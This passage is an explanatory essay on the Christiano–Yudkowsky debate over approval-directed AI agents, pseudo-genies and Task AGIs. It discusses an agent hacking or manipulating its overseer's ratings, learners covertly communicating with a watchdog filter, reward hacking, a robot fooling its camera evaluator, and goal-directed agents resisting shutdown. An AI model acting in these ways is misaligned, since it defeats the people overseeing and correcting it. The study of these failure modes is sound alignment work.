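# Yudkowsky's objections to approval-directed agents and Christiano's replies

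## What an approval-directed agent does and what it was meant to avoid

An approval-directed agent is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that takes whichever action a human overseer would rate highest after thinking about it. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, suggested it as an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own. Alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want, even when the systems are more capable than the people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, doubted that the idea solved much, and the two argued about it in posts and comment threads between 2015 and 2018.

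Christiano was a doctoral student for much of that time. Daniel Filan, introducing him on the podcast AXRP (2021), said that he finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, then joined OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team. Yudkowsky was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI published Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) and described him in the book's front matter as the foremost researcher on "Friendly AI", an older name for much the same subject as alignment.

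The dispute concerns general AI, which can plan and act in most domains at least as well as a person. People usually picture such a system as a goal-directed agent, which chooses the actions whose predicted outcomes best serve its goal. If the designers get that goal slightly wrong, a capable agent will pursue the wrong goal effectively and treat anyone who tries to correct it as an obstacle. Most safety researchers therefore asked how to give machines the right goals, while Christiano asked whether machines needed goals at all.

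### The procedure

Christiano explained the idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* using an agent named Arthur and a human overseer named Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano restated this more compactly. Let V(a) be how good the human operator would judge action a to be, upon reflection. The agent picks the action that maximizes V(a). Arthur cannot know V exactly, so it maximizes its expectation of V(a) given what it knows. A goal-directed agent instead has a utility function U, which scores outcomes, and picks the action with the highest expected U. Consequences matter in both designs, but they matter to Arthur's choice because Hugh considers them when he rates an action.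 Christiano advised Hugh to give the higher rating to whichever action he expects to turn out better.

Christiano considered three ways a programmer might define V. In the easy case, the builders have a system that can answer questions in ordinary language, and they ask it how Hugh would score each action a from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. In a much harder case, the system can handle only exact mathematical statements, so the builders must define "Hugh, upon reflection" as an algorithm. In the third case, the system sees examples of Hugh's ratings and must extrapolate from them. Christiano was least comfortable with this last version and said he would not use it where the stakes were high.

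In the first two versions, nobody has to ask Hugh anything, so he can spend the day on the beach while a thousand Arthurs act on predictions of what he would have said. The rating is hypothetical because the machine would save no labor if a real person had to rate every action. The imagined Hugh can also be better equipped than the real one, with days to think about a decision that Arthur makes in a second, and with powerful computers, assistants and hindsight.

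Hugh needs the help because the weaker of Hugh and Arthur determines the quality of the result. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to Arthur and would look good to Hugh. In Christiano's chess example, an ideal player makes moves that are in fact good, while Arthur makes moves that Hugh would judge good. Arthur would therefore not play a sacrifice if Hugh could never see its point.

Christiano proposed two ways to raise that limit. The first is to have Hugh judge each of Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of the final chess move. Christiano argued that if Arthur makes billions of such choices a second and the imagined Hugh thinks hard about every one, the whole system "can be much smarter than Hugh". The second is to build more powerful agents in stages, with one approval-directed agent advising Hugh or taking his place as overseer of its successor. Both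 depend on Arthur predicting, accurately and with little computation, the judgments of a hypothetical Hugh.

### The bridge

Hugh's rating scale matters as much as his judgment. Christiano showed why with an example in which Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold.

Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing is best if the bridge would hold, and staying is best if it would collapse. Since the bridge has a 99% chance of holding, Arthur's expected rating is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying. Arthur therefore crosses, with a 1% chance of falling into the river. All-or-nothing ratings favor the action most likely to be best, regardless of how bad the outcome is when it isn't.

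One repair is for Hugh to rate by what Arthur could know at the time, so that crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. The other is to make the ratings reflect what is at stake, with a very low rating for a collapse and a small deduction for needless caution. Christiano gave no figures for this, but suppose a safe crossing is rated 1, staying is rated 0.995 whether or not the bridge would have held, and a collapse is rated 0. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying now has 0.995, so Arthur stays.

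Arthur stays if the rating for staying is above 0.99 and drives on if it is below. So Hugh has to get the relative sizes of the ratings right. This is a good part of what the designer of a utility function has to do, though Hugh only has to do it for the choice at hand. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both repairs, and noted that this would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking and why.

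### What Christiano hoped to gain

Christiano thought the largest gain was that nobody has to judge whole futures. To score outcomes properly, an overseer would have to evaluate a future that may run for billions of years and contain worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. That would take wiser people than now exist. Rating a single action requires far less. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the evidence the AI has. To guide an AI's action, Christiano wrote, "I need to know everything that AI system knows — and nothing more." This is easier than judging the far future but still hard when the AI knows a great deal, and he treated whether people could do it with the help of other AI systems as a key open question. If they could, developers could collect real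 ratings and train on them with ordinary supervised learning (learning from labeled examples).

He also wanted to avoid locking in early mistakes. A goal-directed AI with the wrong goal has no reason to change it, since doing so would work against that goal. The same can hold for a flawed decision theory (the rule an agent uses to choose actions given its beliefs and aims) or a bad prior (the probabilities it starts with before seeing evidence). Arthur locks in very little of this. If the best current decision theory recommends something repugnant, Hugh would rate that action low and Arthur would not take it. Arthur can even replace its own way of deciding, or its overseer, if Hugh would approve. Any reflective stability it has (a tendency to keep its way of deciding after examining it) therefore comes from Hugh.

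Errors should also do less damage. Christiano imagined a Hugh so apathetic that he rates everything superficially. The resulting agent, he wrote in the first post, "would just behave lackadaisically", and people would soon notice unless Hugh also approved of hiding the problem. A machine with a misspecified goal, by contrast, has an incentive to hide the error from the people who could fix it. If Arthur turns out to be cleverer than anyone expected, some of that cleverness goes unused. Christiano wrote only that approval-direction "seems to" fail this way, and he had run no experiment. Much of the dispute came to be about whether wrong predictions of Hugh would stay this harmless.

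The last advantage is that the agent will let people switch it off. A goal-directed agent with strict instructions to shut down may keep running if it calculates that it could serve its users better that way. An approval-directed agent shuts down if the user would rate shutting down highest. Christiano applied the same reasoning to a scenario Yudkowsky feared, in which an AI takes its user's brain apart to learn what the user wants. He wrote that it takes no genius to predict that the user would not approve.

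Christiano did not think this settled everything. Yudkowsky and others had hoped to understand how a reasoner could recognize that its own thinking might be flawed and hold back for that reason. Approval-direction makes the agent hold back but doesn't explain how such reasoning would work. Christiano found it acceptable that the approach "just defers the problem to the human overseer."

### Act-based agents and the Task AGI

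Christiano soon came to see approval-directed agents as one type of system that follows its user's short-term preferences about what to do next. He grouped these systems together in Arbital's *Act based agents* and credited Yudkowsky with the name. The fuller Arbital copy of the page lists approval-directed agents; imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do; and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do.

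"Short-term" is a matter of degree. A chess player can have preferences about the next move, keeping a bishop, winning, the respect that a win brings, and living a fulfilling life. Act-based agents serve preferences near the start of that list, though Christiano admitted that it was not entirely clear what separates them from ordinary goal-directed agents. Their common weakness is that they have only as much foresight as their users. Christiano meant them as a stopgap until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than when he wrote.

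Yudkowsky's own alternative, described on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, was a general AI that carries out a series of orders from people, each limited enough to finish with bounded effort and resources. He called it a Task AGI or, borrowing from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a genie. Its opposite is a Sovereign, which acts on its own to pursue long-term goals. A Task AGI can check with its user before and during a job, and its builders can limit its powers to what the job needs. Describing "cure cancer" safely is hard, but plausibly easier than describing everything people value. Yudkowsky thought this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He also recognized problems with the approach, including side effects and the temptation users would face with a powerful, obedient machine.

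An earlier version of the page defined genies by their reliance on the human ability to find short-term strategies that achieve long-term value. Christiano pointed out in the first comment that this definition made every act-based agent a genie. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only agents that carry out short-term goals their programmers have actually chosen. He understood Christiano's agents to instead model how the programmers would connect distant outcomes to present steps, then act on the result. The later wording drops the reference to human foresight and defines genies by their limited scope. Approval-direction has no such limit, since Arthur could run a company for decades if Hugh would approve of each step.

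The remaining difference between the two designs is that the genie asks the human, while the approval-directed agent predicts what the human would say. To Christiano, the genie's only advantage was that it made no errors about what the human would say, and its drawback was that it needed a human in every medium- or long-term decision. Yudkowsky thought those errors were the central problem. The same disagreement appears in another Arbital thread, about an order to paint all the cars pink. Christiano's agent would treat the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of, and would learn from the user's judgments that huge side effects are bad. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky did not expect a machine to learn this easily, and wanted people to solve the problem themselves to be sure it was solved.

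### Where the exchange took place

Christiano published the original post on Medium at the end of 2014, so that readers could comment on individual sentences, and announced it on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. His debate with Yudkowsky took place mostly on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles that has since closed but survives in mirrors. Arbital also carried Christiano's posts, including *Concrete approval-directed agents*, which moves from abstract definitions to systems trained with rewards (reinforcement learning).

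The longest surviving exchange is under the Task AGI page. Under the act-based page, Yudkowsky's objection survives as a paraphrase by Christiano, who then answers it. The GreaterWrong mirror's copies of *Approval directed agents* and *Abstract approval-direction* have no comments, but LessWrong still has a discussion of the original post with other readers. In 2018 Yudkowsky returned to the subject on LessWrong with *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which criticizes a later plan for building sufficiently strong overseers.

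Yudkowsky objected throughout that the proposal moves the alignment problem without solving it. In the Task AGI thread he complained that Christiano seemed to treat the whole problem of Friendly AI as "fully solved as just one step in your argument". Christiano had raised much the same worry in *Abstract approval-direction*, that perhaps the approach only pushes the difficulties "into the internal organization of the agent, or into the definition of V." He agreed that someone would have to define V and build a machine that reliably maximizes it. But he argued that a goal-directed design needs the equivalent of both, and he did not think a better theory of rational agency, then central to MIRI's research, would help solve either problem.

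## Predicting the overseer: when a wrong guess becomes a catastrophe

An approval-directed agent acts on a guess about what its overseer would say, and the guess may be wrong. In late 2015 Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to work out how much harm a wrong guess could do, using a thought experiment Christiano based on Yudkowsky's preferred design, the Task AGI or genie. A Task AGI takes orders from people and checks back with them as it works. The fullest surviving copy of the Arbital thread omits the commenters' names, but the two quote and answer each other closely enough to show who wrote what.

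### From genie to pseudo-genie

Christiano described a way to turn any genie that is safe while people are involved into what he called a pseudo-genie. Wherever the original would consult a person or give one the chance to intervene, the pseudo-genie does so only with some small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the person's response and continues as though the person had given it.

Christiano wanted to reduce the human's part because the work could grow exponentially. People making a long-term decision would want advice from AI systems, and those systems would need human input to make their own decisions. He gave no figures, but if every decision took ten consultations and each of those took ten more, the third level would need a thousand.

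He made two claims about the pseudo-genie. His weak claim was that it fails catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would have failed too. His strong claim was that, if the person behaves sensibly, an inaccurate prediction leads to catastrophe only if it seems "obviously and badly wrong". No predictor is right every time, so the weak claim alone gives a builder little reassurance. If the strong claim holds, the builder only has to prevent errors that bad.

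Christiano set aside one exception, in which the machine comes to believe that it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human. The machine would then predict the superintelligence's answers, which would look absurd to anyone else.

Yudkowsky had complained earlier in the thread that Christiano was treating Friendly AI as solved, because a design that never kills anyone unless it gets a fact wrong would be a full solution in principle. Christiano answered that he was taking the safe genie as given and arguing only that its builders could then remove most of the human work. He called this "one step of ten" in the act-based approach.

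On that understanding, Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong". Something could go wrong if the pseudo-genie consults a real person only once in every hundred questions. That person has not seen the other 99, and may answer differently from someone who had followed the whole job. The machine would then have to learn from the uninformed person's answers how a well-informed person would respond. Yudkowsky also required that the pseudo-genie give the machine no new ways of steering its operator, and he noted that a very detailed prediction of a person might itself be a mind that could suffer.

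Yudkowsky's larger doubt was practical. He did not expect the genies people would want to build to predict their users with known reliability when it mattered most. He agreed that a genie that could do so would probably take far less work to convert than to build.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much even an ordinary genie needs to predict. In Yudkowsky's example, a cautious genie makes a burrito on request. It cannot predict what people would think about the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society, and it doesn't need to. It only needs to avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large ones it expects, so that someone can check them. He thought it more likely than not that this genie would be much easier to build than a machine that predicted harm well enough to need no checking. Christiano doubted that it would be easier. He saw little hope of defining "do no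 harm" without predicting what the user would call a harm, and thought a genie would need similarly good predictions just to carry out its instructions.

### The ten barrels

Yudkowsky's main reservation about the strong claim was the word "obviously". Imagine ten barrels that a human can look into but an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again, and the human shouts that red is nothing like white.

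The human sees this as a gross error, but "red" was the sensible guess for anyone who had only the first nine answers. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a 10/11 chance, or about 91%, that the tenth barrel is red. Better reasoning would not have helped the AI much, because it had not seen inside the barrel.

Apart from some smaller worries, Yudkowsky therefore accepted the strong claim only if "obviously wrong" means obvious to a human. If it means wrong by the standards of good modeling, the tenth barrel is a counterexample. But the claim loses most of its value to a builder under the human reading, because an excellent predictor can still make errors that are obvious to any person.

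The contents of the barrels stood for what he called reflectively consistent degrees of freedom. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines the term for AIs that can modify themselves. A property of such an AI qualifies if it could have several settings and an AI with any one of them would choose to keep it. His main example is a set of values. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killing and doesn't want it. A machine that wants only to make paperclips would likewise refuse a pill that would make it care about people.

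More intelligence does not correct settings like these. An AI that misunderstands general relativity or plays poker badly will probably improve as it gets smarter, but one that wants paperclips will keep wanting them, because by its own standards nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of decision theories and priors, which is why MIRI studied them and left computer vision to others.

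A person's answers to hard questions depend on many such settings, and Yudkowsky supposed that they are "not fully correlated". A predictor could learn nine of them perfectly and still get the tenth wrong. This was also his reason for keeping people involved with very capable machines. Christiano had suggested that a strictly superhuman AI would not need humans, because their only role was to supply abilities that early systems lacked. Yudkowsky replied that humans may also have better settings, such as an intuitive reluctance to give everything away to a blackmailer. A machine that is superhuman at answering well-posed questions can therefore still need humans to direct it correctly.

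The barrel example is less worrying if the AI knows it is guessing. A predictor that is 91% sure, and knows a mistake could be fatal, has good reason to ask someone to look. After 9,999 red barrels, however, Laplace's rule gives a 99.99% chance that the next one is red, and the AI would see little reason to ask. The problem is most serious when a long run of familiar questions has made the predictor confident and the next question differs in a way it cannot detect.

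### A rare but vital remark

Yudkowsky also worried about prediction errors too small to count as blunders. Suppose the original genie has a person check a plan from ten angles, and the person has an independent 40% chance of spotting a flaw on each check. Predicting a miss is reasonable for any one check, but the person will miss the flaw on all ten only about 0.6% of the time. A pseudo-genie that always predicts the more likely result will predict ten misses every time. Yudkowsky thought this exact case improbable, since a real person's misses would tend to be correlated and the original genie would then probably fail as well.

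He took a second version more seriously. In it, a person would say something important in at least one round of commands out of a hundred, and a hundred rounds without it would be catastrophic. If the chance is 1% in each round and the rounds are independent, the person says it at least once in a hundred rounds with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A predictor that always chooses the most likely response is right in 99% of rounds but never says it.

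Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that after 99 silent rounds the person is very likely to speak in the hundredth, so leaving the remark out then is a large error. This is correct if the person's concern builds up over time, but not if the rounds are independent, because the chance of a remark in the hundredth round is then still 1% and silence is still the best single guess. Yudkowsky answered that a system with only partial coverage of human behavior might make this error anyway. There might also be no final round to get right, just a slow decline over a million simulated rounds.

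Builders could partly fix this by having the pseudo-genie draw its predicted responses at random, in proportion to their probability. The remark would then appear about as often as it does in real life, provided the predictor has the rate right. If it estimates the rate at 0.1% instead of 1%, the chance of hearing the remark at least once in a hundred rounds falls from 63% to about 10%. An error that small in any one round would be hard to notice in testing.

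Christiano had already proposed that developers could train a classifier to flag any instruction with even a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection from the human. He thought it would catch most of the instructions to which people really would object. If the rare remark is an objection, such a classifier could flag it in advance. He added that something might go wrong if the machine were searching for plans that the classifier wouldn't flag.

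In his last comment in the thread, Christiano does not address the barrels or the rare remark. Yudkowsky had ended his comment by comparing the problem to a space shuttle that a single O-ring at the wrong temperature can destroy. He suspected that Christiano did not share his sense that enough minor-seeming flaws add up to "automatic death".

### Why Christiano expected harmless errors

Christiano expected algorithms to mispredict people, but his main reply was that "the resulting failures don't look malignant". Both men worried about a capable machine working intelligently toward goals alien to humans. A machine that misreads its user will usually do something the user doesn't quite want, until somebody corrects it. Christiano thought anyone who called misprediction catastrophic had to explain how it leads a machine to pursue alien goals. He added the condition that the machine must understand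 human values to mean whatever humans in fact want.

Christiano used his own death as a test case. He expected that a pseudo-genie predicting his orders would not predict any that would foreseeably lead to the machine killing him, apart from exceptional cases such as his having agreed to it. Predicting this doesn't require a full account of human values or a precise definition of dying. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought the machine would predict such orders, and Yudkowsky answered, "Yes!" Yudkowsky also feared the opposite case, in which the machine correctly predicts approval because a search has found a lethal proposal that the person would approve by mistake.

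Christiano also asked whether losing control of one's machines is much subtler than dying, and so easier for a predictor to get wrong. It probably is somewhat subtler. Almost nobody approves of being killed, so nearly all examples of human judgment will show disapproval of it. But people gladly hand control to machines every day, and a predictor has to learn where they would stop.

On the Arbital page about act-based agents, Christiano argued in general terms that the one right interpretation of human preferences is surrounded by a "massive crater" of good-enough ones. A machine that lands anywhere in the crater will, for example, ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and over time this leads it to the right interpretation. Ryan Carey, another commenter, agreed that actions close to good ones might also be good if the machine chooses among actions humans normally take, but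 he thought a machine that searches for the highest-scoring action could still lead to catastrophe.

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky objected to this optimism because the predictor might learn the wrong rule. From many examples, it could infer that humans take and approve whatever actions maximize expected utility, for a notion of utility close but not identical to their own. It might then kill its users because that is the best action under the values or decision theory it has learned.

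Yudkowsky described how this could happen in the discussion under Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. His example was Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous benefit in return. If you give the promise one chance in a trillion of being true, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value whenever the promised benefit is worth more than a trillion wallets. Suppose a builder who has never heard of this problem gives an AI a prior that favors simple hypotheses and a utility function that adds up benefits. Both look like fair approximations of human thinking, and the AI behaves well throughout training, but it goes wrong once it is powerful enough to meet such cases.

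Yudkowsky feared that a system trained to predict people would learn to add up consequences even if nobody designed it to. Adding up consequences may be the most compact rule that fits the choices people approve, and it would fit them until the system faced a Pascal's mugging, where its prediction would be wrong. The builders would have no warning unless they already knew of the problem and could see inside the system. He wrote that saying the AI will model humans might amount to "sweeping the same unsolved issues under the rug" of the model.

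Christiano wrote on the act-based page, "I'm not impressed by this objection." He argued that a prediction that people would endorse their own deaths is objectively bad, and comically so to a human. He accepted that it was a real question how hard it would be for a machine to notice that such a prediction is bad, or at least uncertain, since people might find this easy only because they are people predicting people. He still thought it was easy to learn that people would not endorse their own deaths. Yudkowsky suspected him of picturing a superintelligence with access to brain scans. Christiano denied this and said he was just as confident about the machine learning systems of the time.

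Christiano has the stronger argument about death itself, because a rule that predicts people will approve of being killed contradicts an enormous number of examples. His reply is weaker for questions that few examples cover, where a wrong rule and the right one agree on nearly all of the machine's examples. Christiano regarded the matter as empirical, but Yudkowsky replied in another Arbital thread that experiments might not settle it in time. He argued that a simple system could appear to have learned a concept perfectly because its test problems were the same kind as its training problems, which leaves the critical assumption untested.

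### Correction by deference

Christiano also replied that the agent doesn't need the right settings at the start. In his comment on the page about reflective degrees of freedom, he agreed that these settings don't fix themselves, but he saw two ways to get them right. Designers can work out the correct values, priors and decision theory and build a machine that holds on to them, or they can build a machine that defers to human judgment, including hypothetical judgment, and adopts whichever settings people would endorse on reflection. He found the second approach much more promising because a machine that can defer to people about values should be able to defer to them about priors in the same way.

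This extends the original proposal on Arbital, in which any reflective stability in Arthur, the agent, comes from Hugh, the overseer. Hugh may become wiser and better informed, and Arthur will want him to. Christiano wrote that the overseer is not stable "but the overseer's values are", and he considered this an advantage.

Deferring to Hugh has a real advantage over building in a fixed goal, because it gives Arthur a prediction problem. What Hugh would say is a fact about the world, so a smarter Arthur with more evidence should predict it better. Making a paperclip maximizer smarter only improves its ability to make paperclips.

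But Arthur normally acts on its prediction of Hugh's approval, and the real Hugh has no say unless Arthur consults him. If Arthur wrongly predicts that Hugh would want it to keep a flawed prior, it keeps the prior. The prior also shapes the prediction, so two agents with the same evidence but different priors can expect different verdicts from Hugh on a question he has never faced, and each will treat its prediction as his judgment. Christiano conceded much of this in the pseudo-genie exchange, where he wrote that predicting humans "almost but not quite" avoids reflectively consistent degrees of freedom, because predictions still depend on the prior.

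So deference does depend on correct prediction, but perhaps only of something simple. Arthur doesn't need to know Hugh's view of Pascal's mugging if it knows that Hugh would want to be asked. Christiano thought even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. The original proposal also had a remedy for cases where Arthur is confident but wrong. When the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes rate asking him above acting, even if Arthur already knows the right answer. Arthur then gets into the habit of asking, including when it mistakenly thinks it knows the answer.

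In his comment on reflective degrees of freedom, Christiano wrote that he knew of no compelling example of an unsolved philosophical question wrecking an act-based agent, and that blackmail and Pascal's mugging "don't seem to come up". Yudkowsky answered with his mugging example. He thought Christiano was assuming a mature form of corrigibility (a machine's readiness to let people correct it) that would catch errors before they did lasting harm, and he objected that some errors "can kill you before you have time to register" them.

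If the pseudo-genie consults a real person on one decision in a hundred, chosen at random, an error it makes every time will reach a person after a hundred decisions on average. That is soon enough if each instance does little damage, but a single irreversible decision has a 99% chance of going ahead without human review. Christiano's rule about high stakes would help, since it directs the consultations to the decisions that most need them. But to follow the rule, Arthur has to recognize those decisions, and a flawed model of what Hugh cares about could mislead it there too.

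## Choosing the highest-rated action: unforeseen consequences and mistaken approval

Yudkowsky thought that the agent, Arthur, could kill its overseer, Hugh, even if it predicted him perfectly. In the pseudo-genie thread, he told Christiano that the proposal had not reached the point where "anything that kills you is a prediction error". In searching for the highest-rated action, Arthur might find a fatal one that Hugh would approve by mistake. Arthur would have predicted Hugh's rating correctly, so the death would not be a prediction error.

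Searching for the highest-rated action makes this worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose Arthur can choose among a million actions, and Hugh would judge all but ten of them correctly. The ten are lethal, but Hugh would rate each of them above every safe action. An agent that picks at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing one of the ten, whereas an agent that picks the highest-rated action is certain to choose one. Testing would probably miss the problem, because builders who check a thousand random actions have only about a 1% chance of seeing a lethal one. Even if Hugh learns to recognize nine of the ten as lethal, Arthur will pick the tenth.

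Yudkowsky used the term "unforeseen maximum" for such an option, which scores highest on the stated criterion but which the designers did not think of and would not want. He also predicted how the argument would go. Christiano would write down a design, Yudkowsky would point to a lethal proposal that it would select, and Christiano would answer that he had left out some "extra weird recursion" that prevents this. If several rounds produced a fully specified design, Yudkowsky expected to conclude that it kills its operator, and he expected Christiano to disagree on grounds that mathematics could not settle. Yudkowsky identified no specific flaw for Christiano to fix in this forecast, but the problem with searching doesn't depend on it.

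Christiano had conceded part of the problem in his original post, writing that an agent that maximizes Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. To address this, he proposed having Hugh's approval guide the agent's internal reasoning as well. In a later discussion of the post, a defender of the idea said that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever process generates the candidate actions, but granted that a long enough search would turn up actions Hugh misjudges even if that process were dumb.

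### Manipulating the ratings

Hugh might also approve a bad action because Arthur has tampered with his judgment. Christiano answered this more precisely by imagining an action X that makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, and an action Y that Hugh always rates 0.1 above X.

Christiano gave only the differences, so suppose Hugh would normally rate X at 0.5 and Y at 0.6, and that taking X would raise those ratings to 0.7 and 0.8. Either way, Hugh rates Y 0.1 higher, so Arthur picks Y. An agent that wants the highest rating it will receive compares 0.7 for taking X with 0.6 for taking Y, and picks X. An agent that maximizes its total future ratings has an even stronger reason to manipulate Hugh. If the increase is permanent and 100 decisions remain, choosing Y every time gives a total of 60, while choosing X once and Y thereafter gives 0.7 + 99 × 0.8 = 79.9.

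The example works because X raises every rating equally. Another reader asked about an argument that would give Hugh an alien value system along with a high opinion of Arthur. Christiano replied by comparing doing nothing with hacking Hugh. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary Hugh rates doing nothing 0.8 and hacking 0, while a hacked Hugh rates them 0 and 1. If Arthur gives probability p to Hugh having been hacked, the expected ratings are 0.8 × (1 − p) for doing nothing and p for hacking, so Arthur hacks if p is above about 44%. Since p depends on what Arthur expects itself to do, a belief that it will hack Hugh can be self-fulfilling. Christiano admitted that it was hard to know what would happen in such a case.

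He relied more on two other protections. The builders can keep each action too small to accomplish a whole takeover, and they can define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened. Both make it harder for Arthur to benefit from corrupting Hugh, but they don't help if Hugh's own judgment is wrong. If Hugh, without being manipulated, would rate a lethal proposal 0.95 and the best safe one 0.9, Arthur picks the lethal one.

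### A second learner that objects

Christiano's main answer to honest mistakes was to help the overseer. In *Concrete approval-directed agents* on Arbital, he described a system with two learners, A and B. A proposes each action, and the system takes it 99% of the time. In the other 1%, B can challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B scores 0. If B challenges it, a human operator decides whether the proposal was good and whether the challenge was appropriate. Each learner gets +1 or −1 accordingly, and A must then propose again.

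B gains on average by challenging whenever it has a better than even chance of persuading the operator. The operator can also start more agents of the same kind to look for faults in the proposal, and these agents' actions always go through the challenge step. This gives the operator a good chance of finding flaws they would have missed alone.

The challenges mainly serve to train A. As with the pseudo-genie, a single lethal action would almost certainly go ahead without review, so the design depends on A having learned from earlier, smaller failures never to propose one. Christiano acknowledged that operators could only learn from failures they survived, and that for some problems even a few failures would be too many.

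Christiano hoped that AI systems could explain their actions nearly as well as they could choose them, and that an operator with AI helpers could judge those explanations as though she were as smart as the agents. He also needed A to be unable to find bad proposals that survive all criticism, which Yudkowsky doubted. Christiano thought B might expose an attempt to deceive the operator. A threat to her, or an attack that makes her computer register approval before she hears from B, would be much harder to recover from. He did not know how well the design would work once the AI systems were significantly more intelligent than their users.

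An earlier version included a "watchdog", a slightly less intelligent filter that checked what A and B produced before the operator saw it. Christiano removed it after realizing that A and B might covertly communicate with the filter, and he called this "a bad omen of surprises to come". It was a small example of the pattern of patches and counterexamples that Yudkowsky had predicted, although Christiano reported this counterexample himself.

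### Painting all the cars pink

Yudkowsky wanted to limit what the machine would search for. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), he asked what it would take to build a Task AGI that people could safely order to paint every car on Earth pink. The AGI should not paint everything in sight to make sure it gets all the cars, or leave behind nanomachines that keep copying themselves after the job is done.

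One subproblem is low impact, or avoiding needless side effects, which the burrito-making genie relied on. Yudkowsky hoped that "big impact" would be simpler to define than "bad impact". But a machine that follows an instruction to minimize its impact too literally might freeze everything within reach, or alter people's brains so that nobody notices the new paint.

Mild optimization means that the machine stops once it is doing the job reasonably well. It also must not build another machine that tries harder. A machine without this property could push its impact as close to zero as possible and find every loophole in the definition of impact. In the example of the million actions, an agent that chose at random from the top-rated 1% would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a lethal one. Jessica Taylor proposed a method of roughly this kind, called quantilization, in 2015.

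Conservatism keeps the machine close to examples that people have already accepted. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not, "odd numbers" fits the evidence, but "odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and includes far fewer numbers. Yudkowsky also wanted a safe way to abort. If someone presses the abort button while the machine is building nanomachines, the nanomachines have to stop too.

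Christiano answered most of these the same way he answered the question of side effects. A user would weigh them when judging an action, and the agent could learn from that. In an Arbital thread, he argued that turning a vague philosophical question into a learning problem makes it technically precise and lets researchers see which parts are hard. He added that later researchers will have better learning systems, so it makes sense to postpone whatever those systems might solve, and that hand-coded solutions had a poor record against learned ones. He was willing to work on particular subproblems by hand, but only after setting everything up as a learning problem and finding out which parts needed it.

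Yudkowsky and Christiano differed over a second burrito example, in which people show a machine five burritos and five other objects, then ask for another burrito. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to learn a concept narrow enough that it would not add botulinum toxin, even though nobody had shown it a poisoned burrito and labeled it as wrong.

Christiano said he felt "hopeless" about getting a machine to extend the concept of a burrito correctly from examples alone. He preferred to define a burrito as whatever some real evaluation process would accept, given enough time. The machine then only has to avoid mistakes about what the evaluator would accept. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a capable learner can use it to earn a high reward, and nobody has to build in conservatism.

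That reply is persuasive if the evaluator is reliable. But the evaluator might accept a burrito made by some exotic process that leaves an undetectable poison. An agent that seeks only the evaluator's acceptance has no reason to avoid that process, while a conservative machine would probably cook something much like the burritos it had seen. Conservatism offers some protection against mistaken approval that Christiano's reply doesn't provide. He accepted that building a good enough evaluator would mean solving several big research problems, but he also objected that a conservative machine would be at a significant disadvantage against less cautious ones.

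Christiano himself gave a real example of a fooled evaluator. The robotics researcher Chelsea Finn had told him about a system that was supposed to put a block in a slot. Instead, the system held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. Christiano believed that adding data on the robot's joint positions had fixed the problem. The researchers could find that fix because they could see where the block really was.

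### Whether experiments could settle it in time

Yudkowsky doubted that experiments could settle such questions in time, whether the systems failed or misleadingly succeeded. If a simple system went wrong, Christiano could say that better prediction would fix it. Yudkowsky imagined answering, "Even if you're right, I'm not sure the world doesn't end before then." He suspected that they also disagreed about how dangerous it is to use a system whose workings nobody understands at an abstract level. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

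Simple learning systems have since shown plenty of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers would not want. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists how often this happened on one task under different instructions. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with an instruction to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. These results show that telling a model about a consideration may not be enough to make the model act on it. They don't refute Christiano's design, because this was not a test of an approval-directed agent.

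### Experiments with approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested the part of the dispute about manipulated ratings. Their agents collected apples in a simulated 3D world. Each agent received its feedback score as the distance between two blocks, so it could change its own score by moving a block.

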